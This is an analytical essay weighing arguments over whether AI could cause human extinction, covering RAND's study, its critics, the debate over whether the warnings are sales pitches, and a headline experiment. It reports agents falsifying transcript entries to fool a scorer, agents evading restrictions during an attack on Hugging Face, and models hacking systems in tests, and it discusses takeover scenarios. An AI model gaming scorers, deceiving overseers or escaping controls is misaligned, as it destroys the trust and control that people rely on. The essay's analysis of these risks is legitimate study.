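Aviation became safe under conditions that AI may not share. A crash kills the people on board but leaves everyone else alive to learn from it. Investigators also have time to find the cause before a very different aeroplane replaces the one that crashed. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry into a case like this, including whether training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months, and frontier developers now release new models about that often. Above all, an aeroplane doesn't interfere with its flight recorder. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained false entries that agents had deliberately created, though the trials were small and obvious, and the entries were meant to fool the scorer, not investigators.

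Ng and Cotra don't disagree much about what happened in July. Koçak and colleagues compared what LeCun said on Fridman's podcast with what was said there by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. They found that the two also agreed about the current state of the technology, but differed over how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun said that every technological breakthrough has brought countermeasures, and that AI breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compared safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, saying it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or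 more.

Yampolskiy's standard is too strict. Aeroplanes have always had faults, and people fly in them because the faults are rare and seldom fatal. If people can recover from most AI failures, AI doesn't need to be perfect either. But LeCun's countermeasures also take time to build, and in July OpenAI hadn't switched on the ones that existed.

If Ng is right, failures of control should become rarer and milder as developers learn from them, even while people use AI more, as happened with flying. But OpenAI reports that so far its models have cheated in more complex ways as they have become more capable. Axios notes that in the weeks after the attack, both Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Some of that increase may only mean that companies have started looking harder for failures, which is also how aviation began to improve.

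## Whether an AI out of control could kill everyone

The third premise is that a very capable AI would kill every human being if people lost control of it. Soares means this literally. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he says he expects "the last human drawing the last breath" and thinks this is the most likely outcome. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of his and Yudkowsky's book, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but whether that would lead to extinction is "more controversial".

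### Why the last survivors matter

There are about 8.3 billion people. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave 830,000 alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 8,300, a catastrophe would have to kill all but one person in every million. A plague that killed nine people in ten would leave 830 million, which is 100,000 times as many.

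The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill, because they would include people on remote islands, crews at sea and anyone resistant to the disease. A weapon that killed 99% of people the first time would therefore probably kill a smaller share of the survivors the second time. People would also react. Vermeer expects communities to cut themselves off in a pandemic that threatened the species, and to move as far as the poles if the climate became unbearable elsewhere.

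People who survived a catastrophe might still die out later. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes Vermeer's team warning that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people lived through the first one. Our record of survival is also less reassuring than it seems, because only a species that has survived can look back on its record. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped people out if they had happened now.

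### RAND's search for a way to do it

Vermeer published RAND's study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, with an engineer and a mathematician in May 2025. They were sceptical of AI doom and started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single good counterexample would refute this, so they tried to find one. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. This approach avoids part of Andreessen's complaint about testing, because people can work out whether a particular weapon would reach everybody even though nobody can run the experiment.

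The team looked at nuclear war first. A government might give AI a role in its nuclear decisions, or an AI might deceive the people in charge or gain control of the weapons without permission. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that the team thought safeguards would prevent AI from causing a nuclear attack "at present", though that could change. Vermeer doesn't think an AI would kill everyone even if it fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People are too dispersed, there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

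The team was less sure about engineered disease. It could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. In principle, a disease could kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would have to find the communities it didn't reach and kill them in some other way. By then the power stations and data centres that the AI ran on would probably be shutting down, because the people who maintained them would be dead.

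The third scenario was deliberate climate change. The team concluded that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction even if AI sped it up. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable quotes the team as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team said "potential" because they found it unclear what AI would contribute. Anyone trying this, human or machine, would have to hide a huge industrial effort from the rest of the world.

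Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

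They thought it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

Critics of the warnings have made the study sound more reassuring than it is. The L.A. Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says the team acknowledged that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be. That is hard to reconcile with the climate scenario, or with Vermeer's statement that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all. The column also quotes his more recent remark that predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they all rest on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. His two remarks are consistent, because something can be possible even if nobody can forecast it.

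The first item on the list is the most doubtful. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is true of those three because they are all attacks. But in the argument that Kovarik and colleagues examined, the AI kills people only as a side effect of taking apart their surroundings for resources. People have driven many species to extinction in a similar way, by clearing their habitat for farms. An AI that kept covering the Earth with power plants and data centres could do the same to us without having extinction as an objective. This would take longer than an attack and everyone would see it coming, so it could happen only if people had already lost the power to stop it.

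### Whether the people who predict extinction know enough

Marcus published his post on 10 September 2026, after Coxon had told CNN's Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus says that some of Coxon's claims fall outside his expertise, and he says the same of the worried camp in general. He argues that there is less reason to believe that people at these companies understand how the world works beyond their technical field. He says they constantly underestimate humanity and "seem to know not the slightest thing about how war works". That matters because they are imagining a war between people and machines, whether or not they say so.

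Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the best attempt he has seen to explain how AI would kill everyone. He likes it as a call to arms but finds its account of how this would happen weak and unconvincing. Lawfare similarly lists whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity among three questions the book leaves open.

The argument about engineered disease illustrates Marcus's complaint. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, told Scripps News that it is "very easy" for him to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares suggested that an AI might not need the person, because it could use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, was much more doubtful. He compared the work to building a Lego model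 without the instructions, where one misplaced piece collapses the whole thing, and said that if it were easy, drug design would be easy too.

Xing's objection deserves to be taken seriously because Xing knows both fields. It doesn't settle the matter, since Larsen is imagining a system that is better at biology than Xing is. But even that system would need to run experiments, which take time, equipment and materials, and somebody might notice them.

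Marcus's criticism is a good reason to distrust the details of these stories, but a weaker reason to dismiss their conclusion. RAND has studied war and weapons for decades, and its team found that causing human extinction would be very hard but not impossible. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, so judging how such a war would go is outside his field too.

Marcus's confidence also depends on the date in his title, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. When people asked him about AI risk in 2023, he described how someone might use AI to manipulate markets, the wrong country might get the blame, and the quarrel might escalate to nuclear war. But he added, according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, "Extinction? I don't know." His advice about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, was "Don't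 panic. Don't dismiss." His claim about 2030 seems well founded, because an AI that killed everyone by then would soon stop working unless it could run its own power stations and repair its own hardware. This argument is weaker for later dates.

### How specific an explanation has to be

Soon after the one-sentence statement of May 2023, a professor of AI argued in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that extinction is "a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations", and that those who predict it have the burden of giving them. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, listed eight kinds of risk on its website, including manipulated news and oppressive governments. The professor could see how one of them, the use of AI to make weapons, might lead to extinction, but not the other seven. He also pointed out that when Sam Altman, OpenAI's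 chief executive, was twice asked for his worst case at a Senate hearing, Altman said only that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

The explanations have not improved much since. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) still describes accounts of extinction risk as mostly vague, and proposes setting out the path to each disaster step by step. Coxon wrote in September 2026 that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", and that he needed to work on it.

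Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes a scenario from the AI Futures Project's website in which an AI kills most people with biological weapons and then uses drones to hunt down the rest. This scenario at least accounts for the problem of the last survivors. But the probabilities of its steps multiply, as in Carlsmith's six steps, so each added detail makes the story less likely to come true as told. A detailed scenario can show that extinction is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely extinction is. Refuting one scenario also doesn't show that no other is possible.

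It would be unreasonable to demand an exact account of how an AI would kill everyone. But it seems fair to ask how any such plan would deal with the obstacles RAND found, especially how the AI would reach isolated people and keep itself running once its human helpers were dead.

### The reply from chess

The usual answer is that nobody should expect to predict the moves of a much more capable opponent. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without knowing how. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, makes a similar argument in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It says RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and the climate, and that RAND's researchers were in effect trying to guess the thoughts of something vastly cleverer than themselves.

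This is a sound criticism of anyone who treats RAND's three scenarios as a complete list. But making it means admitting that the people who expect extinction can't say how it would happen, so it doesn't answer the request for an explanation. A reader objected in a comment under the post that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the obvious first step would be to name a strategy RAND had missed.

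The comparison with chess also supports less than it seems to. We expect the grandmaster to win because we have seen thousands of such games, all starting from equal positions. A grandmaster with only a king left can't win, however well he plays, so skill can't make up for every lack of resources. Winning at chess also requires only trapping the king, so a beginner can safely predict that he will lose, but not that the grandmaster will take all his pawns. Similarly, greater intelligence is a better reason to expect an AI to defeat humanity than to expect it to kill everyone.

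### Killing slowly, and through people

The Observatory mainly argues that RAND looked at events in the wrong order. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone to take over. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, by the Observatory's figure, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that gained control of humanity in this way could then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". It wouldn't need many robots, because it could hire people or win them over with false stories, and some might never know what they were helping to do.

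Later events in the Netherlands support this argument only in part. Control did make mass murder much easier, and the occupiers killed about three-quarters of the country's Jews. But many of the rest survived in hiding, and the occupiers did not want to kill most of the other Dutch people. An AI that had already won would need another reason to kill everyone, since people would no longer threaten it. It might want the land and energy they use, or it might not care whether they lived.

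Extinction is more plausible over a longer period. If an AI with permanent control had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of wiping people out (an invented number), the chance of extinction would be about 1% over ten years and about 63% over a thousand. But this argument can't support Coxon's "by the end of the decade" or Hubinger's ten years, the claims that alarmed people in September 2026, because it depends on a much longer period.

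Acting through people is also risky for the AI, because any helper might talk, refuse or work out what is going on. And as Richards and colleagues argued, an AI that depends on people has to keep some of them alive, so it must learn to do without them before it can kill everyone. This reply therefore delays the need for RAND's fourth capability but doesn't remove it. It also depends almost entirely on the second premise, because a slow extinction is possible only if people can't take back control at any point along the way.

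### When extinction becomes disempowerment

The remaining reply is that whether everyone dies hardly matters, because permanent disempowerment would also be an existential catastrophe. The Observatory calls loss of control "the most important existential AI threat model" and objects that RAND left it out.

A reader commented under the post that this "moves the goalpost", because RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. The Observatory answered that loss of control makes killing everyone easier, which is a fair point about extinction and repeats the argument from Rotterdam. But the claim that disempowerment would be terrible even if nobody died is a separate one. It would be true even if RAND's hypothesis were correct, so it is a good reason not to feel safe after reading the study but doesn't suggest that the study is wrong.

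The change matters most when somebody estimates a probability. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw a chance of maybe 20% that within a year misaligned AI would stop a person from living normally "because you are dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage such as a major war. All of that could happen without humanity coming close to extinction. Hubinger and Soares speak of "all humans" and the "last breath", so they can't fall back on disempowerment when someone asks how the last survivors would die.

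People who do fall back on it no longer need the third premise, so their case is easier to make. They may still want governments to do the same things, because anyone trying to prevent extinction by a rogue AI would also start by trying to keep control of it. But they now have to show that the loss would be permanent. Every human empire so far has fallen, often because its rulers died or quarrelled over who should succeed them. An AI wouldn't grow old and might be able to watch everyone at once, so it could rule for much longer. It would still depend on machines that wear out, and perhaps on copies of itself that might come to disagree. Permanence is about as hard to establish as the death of everyone, and critics have paid it far less attention.

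## Whether the warnings are a sales pitch or a distraction

Many critics question the motive for the warnings rather than the three premises. They say a company would announce that its own product might kill everyone because the announcement is good for business. Others complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. The two complaints often appear together, but only the first is about the speakers' motives.

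### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Suppose a start-up claims that its app can predict what anyone will buy, and a columnist warns that the app will end free will. Both are telling the public that the app works, even though they disagree about whether it is a good thing. Vice, which interviewed Vinsel for a podcast, also applied the word to alarm about social media and biogenetics, and admitted that its own technology writers were often fond of the genre.

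The people who warn that AI could cause human extinction often work for the companies building it. Richard Seymour argues in the Jacobin article that these insiders are also telling the world that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment.

But a warning is only criti-hype if the claims it accepts are inflated. Anyone who said in 1945 that atomic bombs could destroy cities was repeating what the makers said, and it was true. A critic who calls the warnings criti-hype is therefore assuming that AI is overrated, not showing it. Seymour offers a separate argument, that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers use "goal" as shorthand for a regular pattern in the model's output, and people who warn of extinction treat that shorthand as a real cause that can generate further goals, such as self-preservation.

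Seymour may be right that models don't want anything, but a system can affect the world without wanting to, as a thermostat does when it heats a house. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), which summarises his article, reports that he sees the attack on Hugging Face as programs doing what OpenAI had set them up to do, since it had given them tools and relaxed their safeguards. OpenAI did do both, but the agents also got round the restrictions it had kept in place. Seymour's argument is a good reason to be careful with words like "want", but it does little to show that the danger is inflated.

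### What the critics accuse the companies of

The bluntest critics say that people who warn of extinction don't believe their own warnings. Bode writes in *Selling You The End Of The World* that doomsday scenarios exist to misrepresent what software can do and to scare lawmakers into passing terrible laws. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told a conference in Berlin that the warnings were "made up", according to NDTV Profit.

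The computer scientist Cal Newport condemns AI companies whether or not they believe their own warnings. In *Dear AI Companies*, he calls the warnings "doom trolling" and imagines Ford publishing a report that its trucks may soon burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist. He argues that companies that believe their warnings must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that those that don't are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

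A milder accusation is that the speakers are sincere but their warnings still sell the product. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He reasons that people will use AI for everything only if they think it is extraordinarily good, and that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle their email. Seymour also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Law professor Ryan Calo took a similar view of the one-sentence statement of 2023, several of whose signatories were his friends and mentors. He wrote in Undark that most of them were genuinely concerned, but that "doomsaying is great marketing".

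Other critics think the companies want particular laws. Andrew Ng told the summit in New Delhi that fear brings AI companies publicity and persuades investors that their technology is powerful. He also said that companies that have spent billions on their models use the fear to get regulators to block competing free models. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

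In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, thinks AI companies want to escape regulation. He compares them with tobacco companies. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He says AI companies have found a new method, talking about enormous future dangers so that present ones look small.

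Ng says the companies want strict rules and Kayser-Bril says they want weak ones, though the two are usually counted on the same side. Both could be right about a company that wanted strict rules for its rivals' models and weak ones for its own products. Otherwise, evidence for one claim tends to be evidence against the other.

| Accusation | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
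|---|---|---|
| The speakers don't believe the warnings | Alarm in public and calm in private | Alarm from the same people before they had anything to sell |
| The warnings are sincere but sell AI | Customers or investors value AI more after a warning | Warnings that cost the company sales, money or political support |
| The companies want to shut out rivals | Support for strict rules on powerful or free models | Opposition to such rules |
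| The companies want to avoid rules on present products | Resistance to those rules, along with talk of future dangers | Support for binding rules on what they sell now |

### Who warns and who doesn't

Most companies that sell AI don't talk about extinction, though they presumably would if it were a good way to sell AI. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he said "more hysterical". Two years earlier, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he had invited Elon Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about human-level AI showing up. Huang, who has probably gained as much from the AI boom as anyone, ridicules the warnings.

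AI leaders' beliefs before they had companies to run seem to predict who gives warnings at least as well as financial need does. OpenAI and Anthropic have to convince investors that a single technology is worth a fortune, while Meta has other profitable businesses, which explains well enough why Meta doesn't give such warnings. Financial need is a weaker explanation for Mistral, a French developer with no older business to fall back on, which has raised money without telling people that its models might kill them. It also doesn't explain why the head of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement, since DeepMind belongs to one of the richest companies in the world.

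Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports that their themes are empowerment and efficiency. Those he describes show AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and helping with a eulogy. Companies control the content of their commercials, so if they thought fear of extinction attracted customers, you would expect them to use it there.

In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) makes the same point with a joke about a door-to-door salesman. The salesman's microwave cooks perfectly, but it also paralyses the family and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Smith says he would call the FBI. The joke is a good answer to the claim that the warnings win customers, but not to Ng's claim about investors, because an investor can own part of the company without having to live with the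 microwave.

Alex Kantrowitz, a technology journalist, writes in his newsletter, Big Technology, that if the warnings of September 2026 were marketing, they were a "massive failure". American politicians responded by calling for hearings and pauses, which could slow the building of data centres just when OpenAI and Anthropic need to grow quickly to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. He does think speaking out can be good marketing for the whistleblowers themselves, who may get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but he adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say.

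Kantrowitz's argument counts heavily against the idea that the companies planned those particular warnings. It counts less against Serazio, who doesn't claim that anybody planned them. Such talk may also have helped the companies for years, while they were small and needed believers, and then begun to hurt them once voters were listening.

### Whether the warnings follow the money

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* cites timing as evidence. In January 2026, Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay about the dangers of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. In May, on the day Axios reported Jack Clark's forecast of AI that builds its own successor, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic hoped to raise tens of billions more. The New Republic says this is "not coincidental".

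The timing could easily be a coincidence, because Anthropic often issues warnings and often raises money. Suppose a company announces two large funding rounds a year and issues one warning a month. Each warning has about a 9% chance (2 × 17 ÷ 365) of falling in the 17 days before a round, so about one a year would do so by chance. Investors also rarely agree to put in $30 billion within 17 days, so they were probably already talking to Anthropic when the essay appeared. Anthropic might still have timed the essay to help close the deal. To find out, someone would have to list all of Amodei's public statements, hopeful and fearful, and see whether the fearful ones cluster before funding rounds. "Machines of Loving Grace", his long and mostly hopeful essay of October 2024, would not fit that pattern, because he published it while Anthropic was looking for money.

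Sam Altman's statements fit the sales theory even less well. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he addressed Congress in 2023, he left this threat out and listed concerns such as privacy, children's safety and disinformation, as *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* points out on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He didn't mention extinction in a September 2024 essay on the future of AI. He did sign the one-sentence statement two weeks after the hearing, but on the whole he talked about extinction less as he had more to sell.

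Altman may have used the fear of extinction while he needed idealistic researchers and donors, then dropped it once he needed customers and allies in Congress. That would be a good reason to distrust him, but someone who thought fear of doom sold AI wouldn't drop it when he needed customers.

The fear is also older than the companies. Yudkowsky was writing about it well before DeepMind was founded in 2010, and Bostrom's book came out the year before OpenAI was founded. If Anyone Builds It says that its authors spoke to Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI and told them that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Seymour doesn't dispute this history. He uses it to argue that the fear was a reason to build AI from the start ("The risk is the justification"), because OpenAI's founders justified the company partly as a safer rival to DeepMind. The reasoning is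 that worse people will build AI if conscientious people don't.

His point supports the milder accusation, since a sincere warning can attract money and talented staff as well as an insincere one. The history makes it much harder to believe that the warnings are lies. Altman would have had to start pretending before he had a company, and Coxon says that executives are more frightened in private than in the press, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were lying. But Coxon is only one witness, and outsiders can't check what he heard.

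Newport's dilemma doesn't prove that the companies are lying either. Suppose the head of a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if only its rivals build superintelligence, and at 12% if the company stays in the race. Staying would then seem safer, even to someone who was terrified. That belief is convenient for anyone the race is making rich, and Newport is right to demand that such a person also try to stop the rivals. But people often act badly on beliefs they really hold. By September, Newport seemed to assume the fears were sincere. Responding to Hubinger and Marks, he objected that Anthropic's staff were building something they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction, and elsewhere he called people who talk about extinction "true believers".

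### What the companies ask of lawmakers

California's Senate Bill 1047 was a useful test of the accusation of regulatory capture. Proposed in 2024, it would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest and most expensive models. Many opponents said it would make releasing powerful models for free too risky, which is the outcome Ng thinks the big companies want. But Google and OpenAI fought the bill, as did Meta, which had more obvious reasons to because it gave its models away. Anthropic offered cautious support after winning amendments, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic's position is consistent with Ng's theory, but also with the company being worried about AI. OpenAI's opposition is more informative, because a company trying to shut out free competitors had little reason to oppose such a bill.

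The best evidence for the critics comes from May 2023. That month Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful models, signed the statement on extinction, and said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its rules became too burdensome. In Undark, Calo called the threat to leave "telling". Licensing would have hindered newcomers, while the European rules would have applied to ChatGPT, which OpenAI was already selling. Altman withdrew the threat within days, but it suggests that he preferred regulation that concerned the future or other companies.

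Kayser-Bril believes that this approach worked in Europe. When the European Commission listed the risks of AI in 2021, it didn't include the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the statement on extinction in a speech and praised American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later. She later pushed for a weaker AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Kayser-Bril doubts that the companies secretly planned this and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

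Those events did happen in that order, but ChatGPT was released between the two lists of risks and might have changed the second one anyway. Von der Leyen could also have wanted a weaker law because she feared that Europe would fall behind the United States and China. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 covered both kinds of danger, regulating systems that might discriminate against job applicants and putting extra duties on developers of the most powerful models. So in this case, talk of future danger seems to have accompanied more regulation of AI companies. Kayser-Bril also treats the open letter of March 2023 as part of the industry's strategy. Musk signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

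His comparison with tobacco can also be used against him. He says that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. Swoboda and colleagues similarly observe, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, that tobacco and energy executives minimised risks rather than exaggerated them. If companies have protected themselves for seventy years by denying danger, we should need strong evidence before believing that some now protect themselves by warning of it. That is possible, but the more familiar explanation is that some of the people in charge are worried.

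Requests for regulation are hard to interpret even when they are public. A company that supports a national law might want to be regulated, or to have one mild law replace several stricter state laws. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan have called for slower AI development. A slowdown would delay Anthropic's income, but if it applied to every company, it would also keep Anthropic near the front. The most convincing evidence against regulatory capture would be a company's support for a rule that hurt it more than its competitors.

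### What a motive can't prove

Suppose leaked emails proved that a developer had planned its warnings to raise its share price. We would have good reason to ignore that developer's opinions, but we would learn nothing new about whether a superintelligent system would obey people. If Anyone Builds It says that whether discussing a danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger is real. Fire, for example, is a real danger even though companies that sell smoke alarms benefit when people are afraid of it.

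If a motive makes someone's testimony worthless, the testimony should count for nothing. It shouldn't count as evidence for the opposite view.

People who dismiss the danger have financial interests too. Huang sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups, many of which benefit from free models. If having a financial interest made a claim false, Altman's warning and Huang's reassurance would both be false, but they can't both be false. The website says its authors began warning people with "zero corporate incentives". That seems true, but they now have a bestselling book about the danger, so we would have to ignore them too by the sceptics' standard.

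### The argument from distraction

The complaint that the warnings are a distraction would matter even if every warning were sincere. Its best-known statement is a June 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The editorial argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, and that this competition encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argues that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told Nature that open letters from industry leaders limit who counts as an expert.

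*Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion, which contrasts "fearmongering narratives" with "serious discussion about actual risks". The word "actual" implies that extinction isn't a real risk. But if AI might cause human extinction, then extinction is one of the actual risks, so the editorial needs some other argument to rule it out.

Swoboda and colleagues rebuild the argument from this editorial and similar writing:

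1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - more hype and investment;
   - executives who dominate the debate on policy while arguing that their companies should regulate themselves;
   - companies that steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - politicians who direct their bills at possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm AI does today.

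They doubt nearly all of it. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone discussed extinction. Whistleblowers alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which a company trying to steer the discussion toward danger would be unlikely to do. Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on current problems such as deepfakes.

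They also deny that attention to one risk must come at the expense of another, though they accept that there may be trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased and abusive text out of training data helps with present harms but might do little to prevent an AI takeover. Calo had insisted in Undark that money and attention are finite, and that those who signed the 2023 statement conceded this when they called preventing extinction a global "priority". Both sides have a point, because a budget is finite but the total concern about AI isn't fixed. A frightening story could lead a parliament to spend more time on AI in general.

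One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of March 2023. His affiliation is relevant, but it doesn't make the reasoning wrong. A bigger weakness is that most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Warnings of extinction seem an unlikely reason for this, since Trump calls the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Governments can neglect AI's present harms even when they dismiss such warnings.

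Kak's complaint about who gets to speak is harder to rebut. In the autumn of 2026, Ball described how the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire could only answer "Wow" when Geoffrey Hinton told her that a chance of extinction above 10% was not unreasonable. Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how news coverage decides who is an expert, and he says critics are either ignored or put in a "sceptics box". Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics and politicians also signed the 2023 statement. Their signatures show that the worry isn't confined to industry, but they don't help people who study other harms to be heard. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries, arguing that wealthy countries' concern with existential risk encourages investment in technology while people elsewhere bear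 the costs.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) suggests that hype can cause harm more directly. It says that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and makes people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. This is plausible for hype in general but less clear for warnings of extinction, which may make people less willing to let AI choose their medical treatment.

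### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether frightening stories about AI crowd out other worries. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people in May (half American, half British), and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

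The study assigned people to four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions: one group's were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's about its present harms, and the third's about its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each outcome would matter if it happened.

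People worried more about present harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, raising the average rating on a five-point scale by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is roughly equivalent to one person in four moving up a point. This gives some support to critics who say that warnings make AI look powerful. But people can believe AI could do terrible damage without believing it is worth paying for.

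These were the effects of the existential headlines on people's views of present harms:

| What people rated | Experiment | Change | Still significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| The same (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
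| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Just short |
| The same (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

The correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance even if all of them were false. The only result in the table that suggests distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, and it did not reappear in the larger third one. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true change in the third experiment between −0.2 and +0.4, so the experiment could have missed a small distraction but probably not one of 0.42. The second experiment also differed in that half the participants were British and each person rated only one statement of each type. The title's "do not distract" is therefore a little too strong. In their results section, Hoes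 and Gilardi report only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, and Hoes told the University of Zurich that attention to long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Oddly, participants also rated the impact of existential outcomes about the same as that of present harms, even though the question asked them to suppose that each had happened. Few people would say that everyone's death matters about as much as biased software, so many participants probably weren't imagining literal extinction. They had also read only five headlines, and months of coverage like that of September 2026 might affect people differently.

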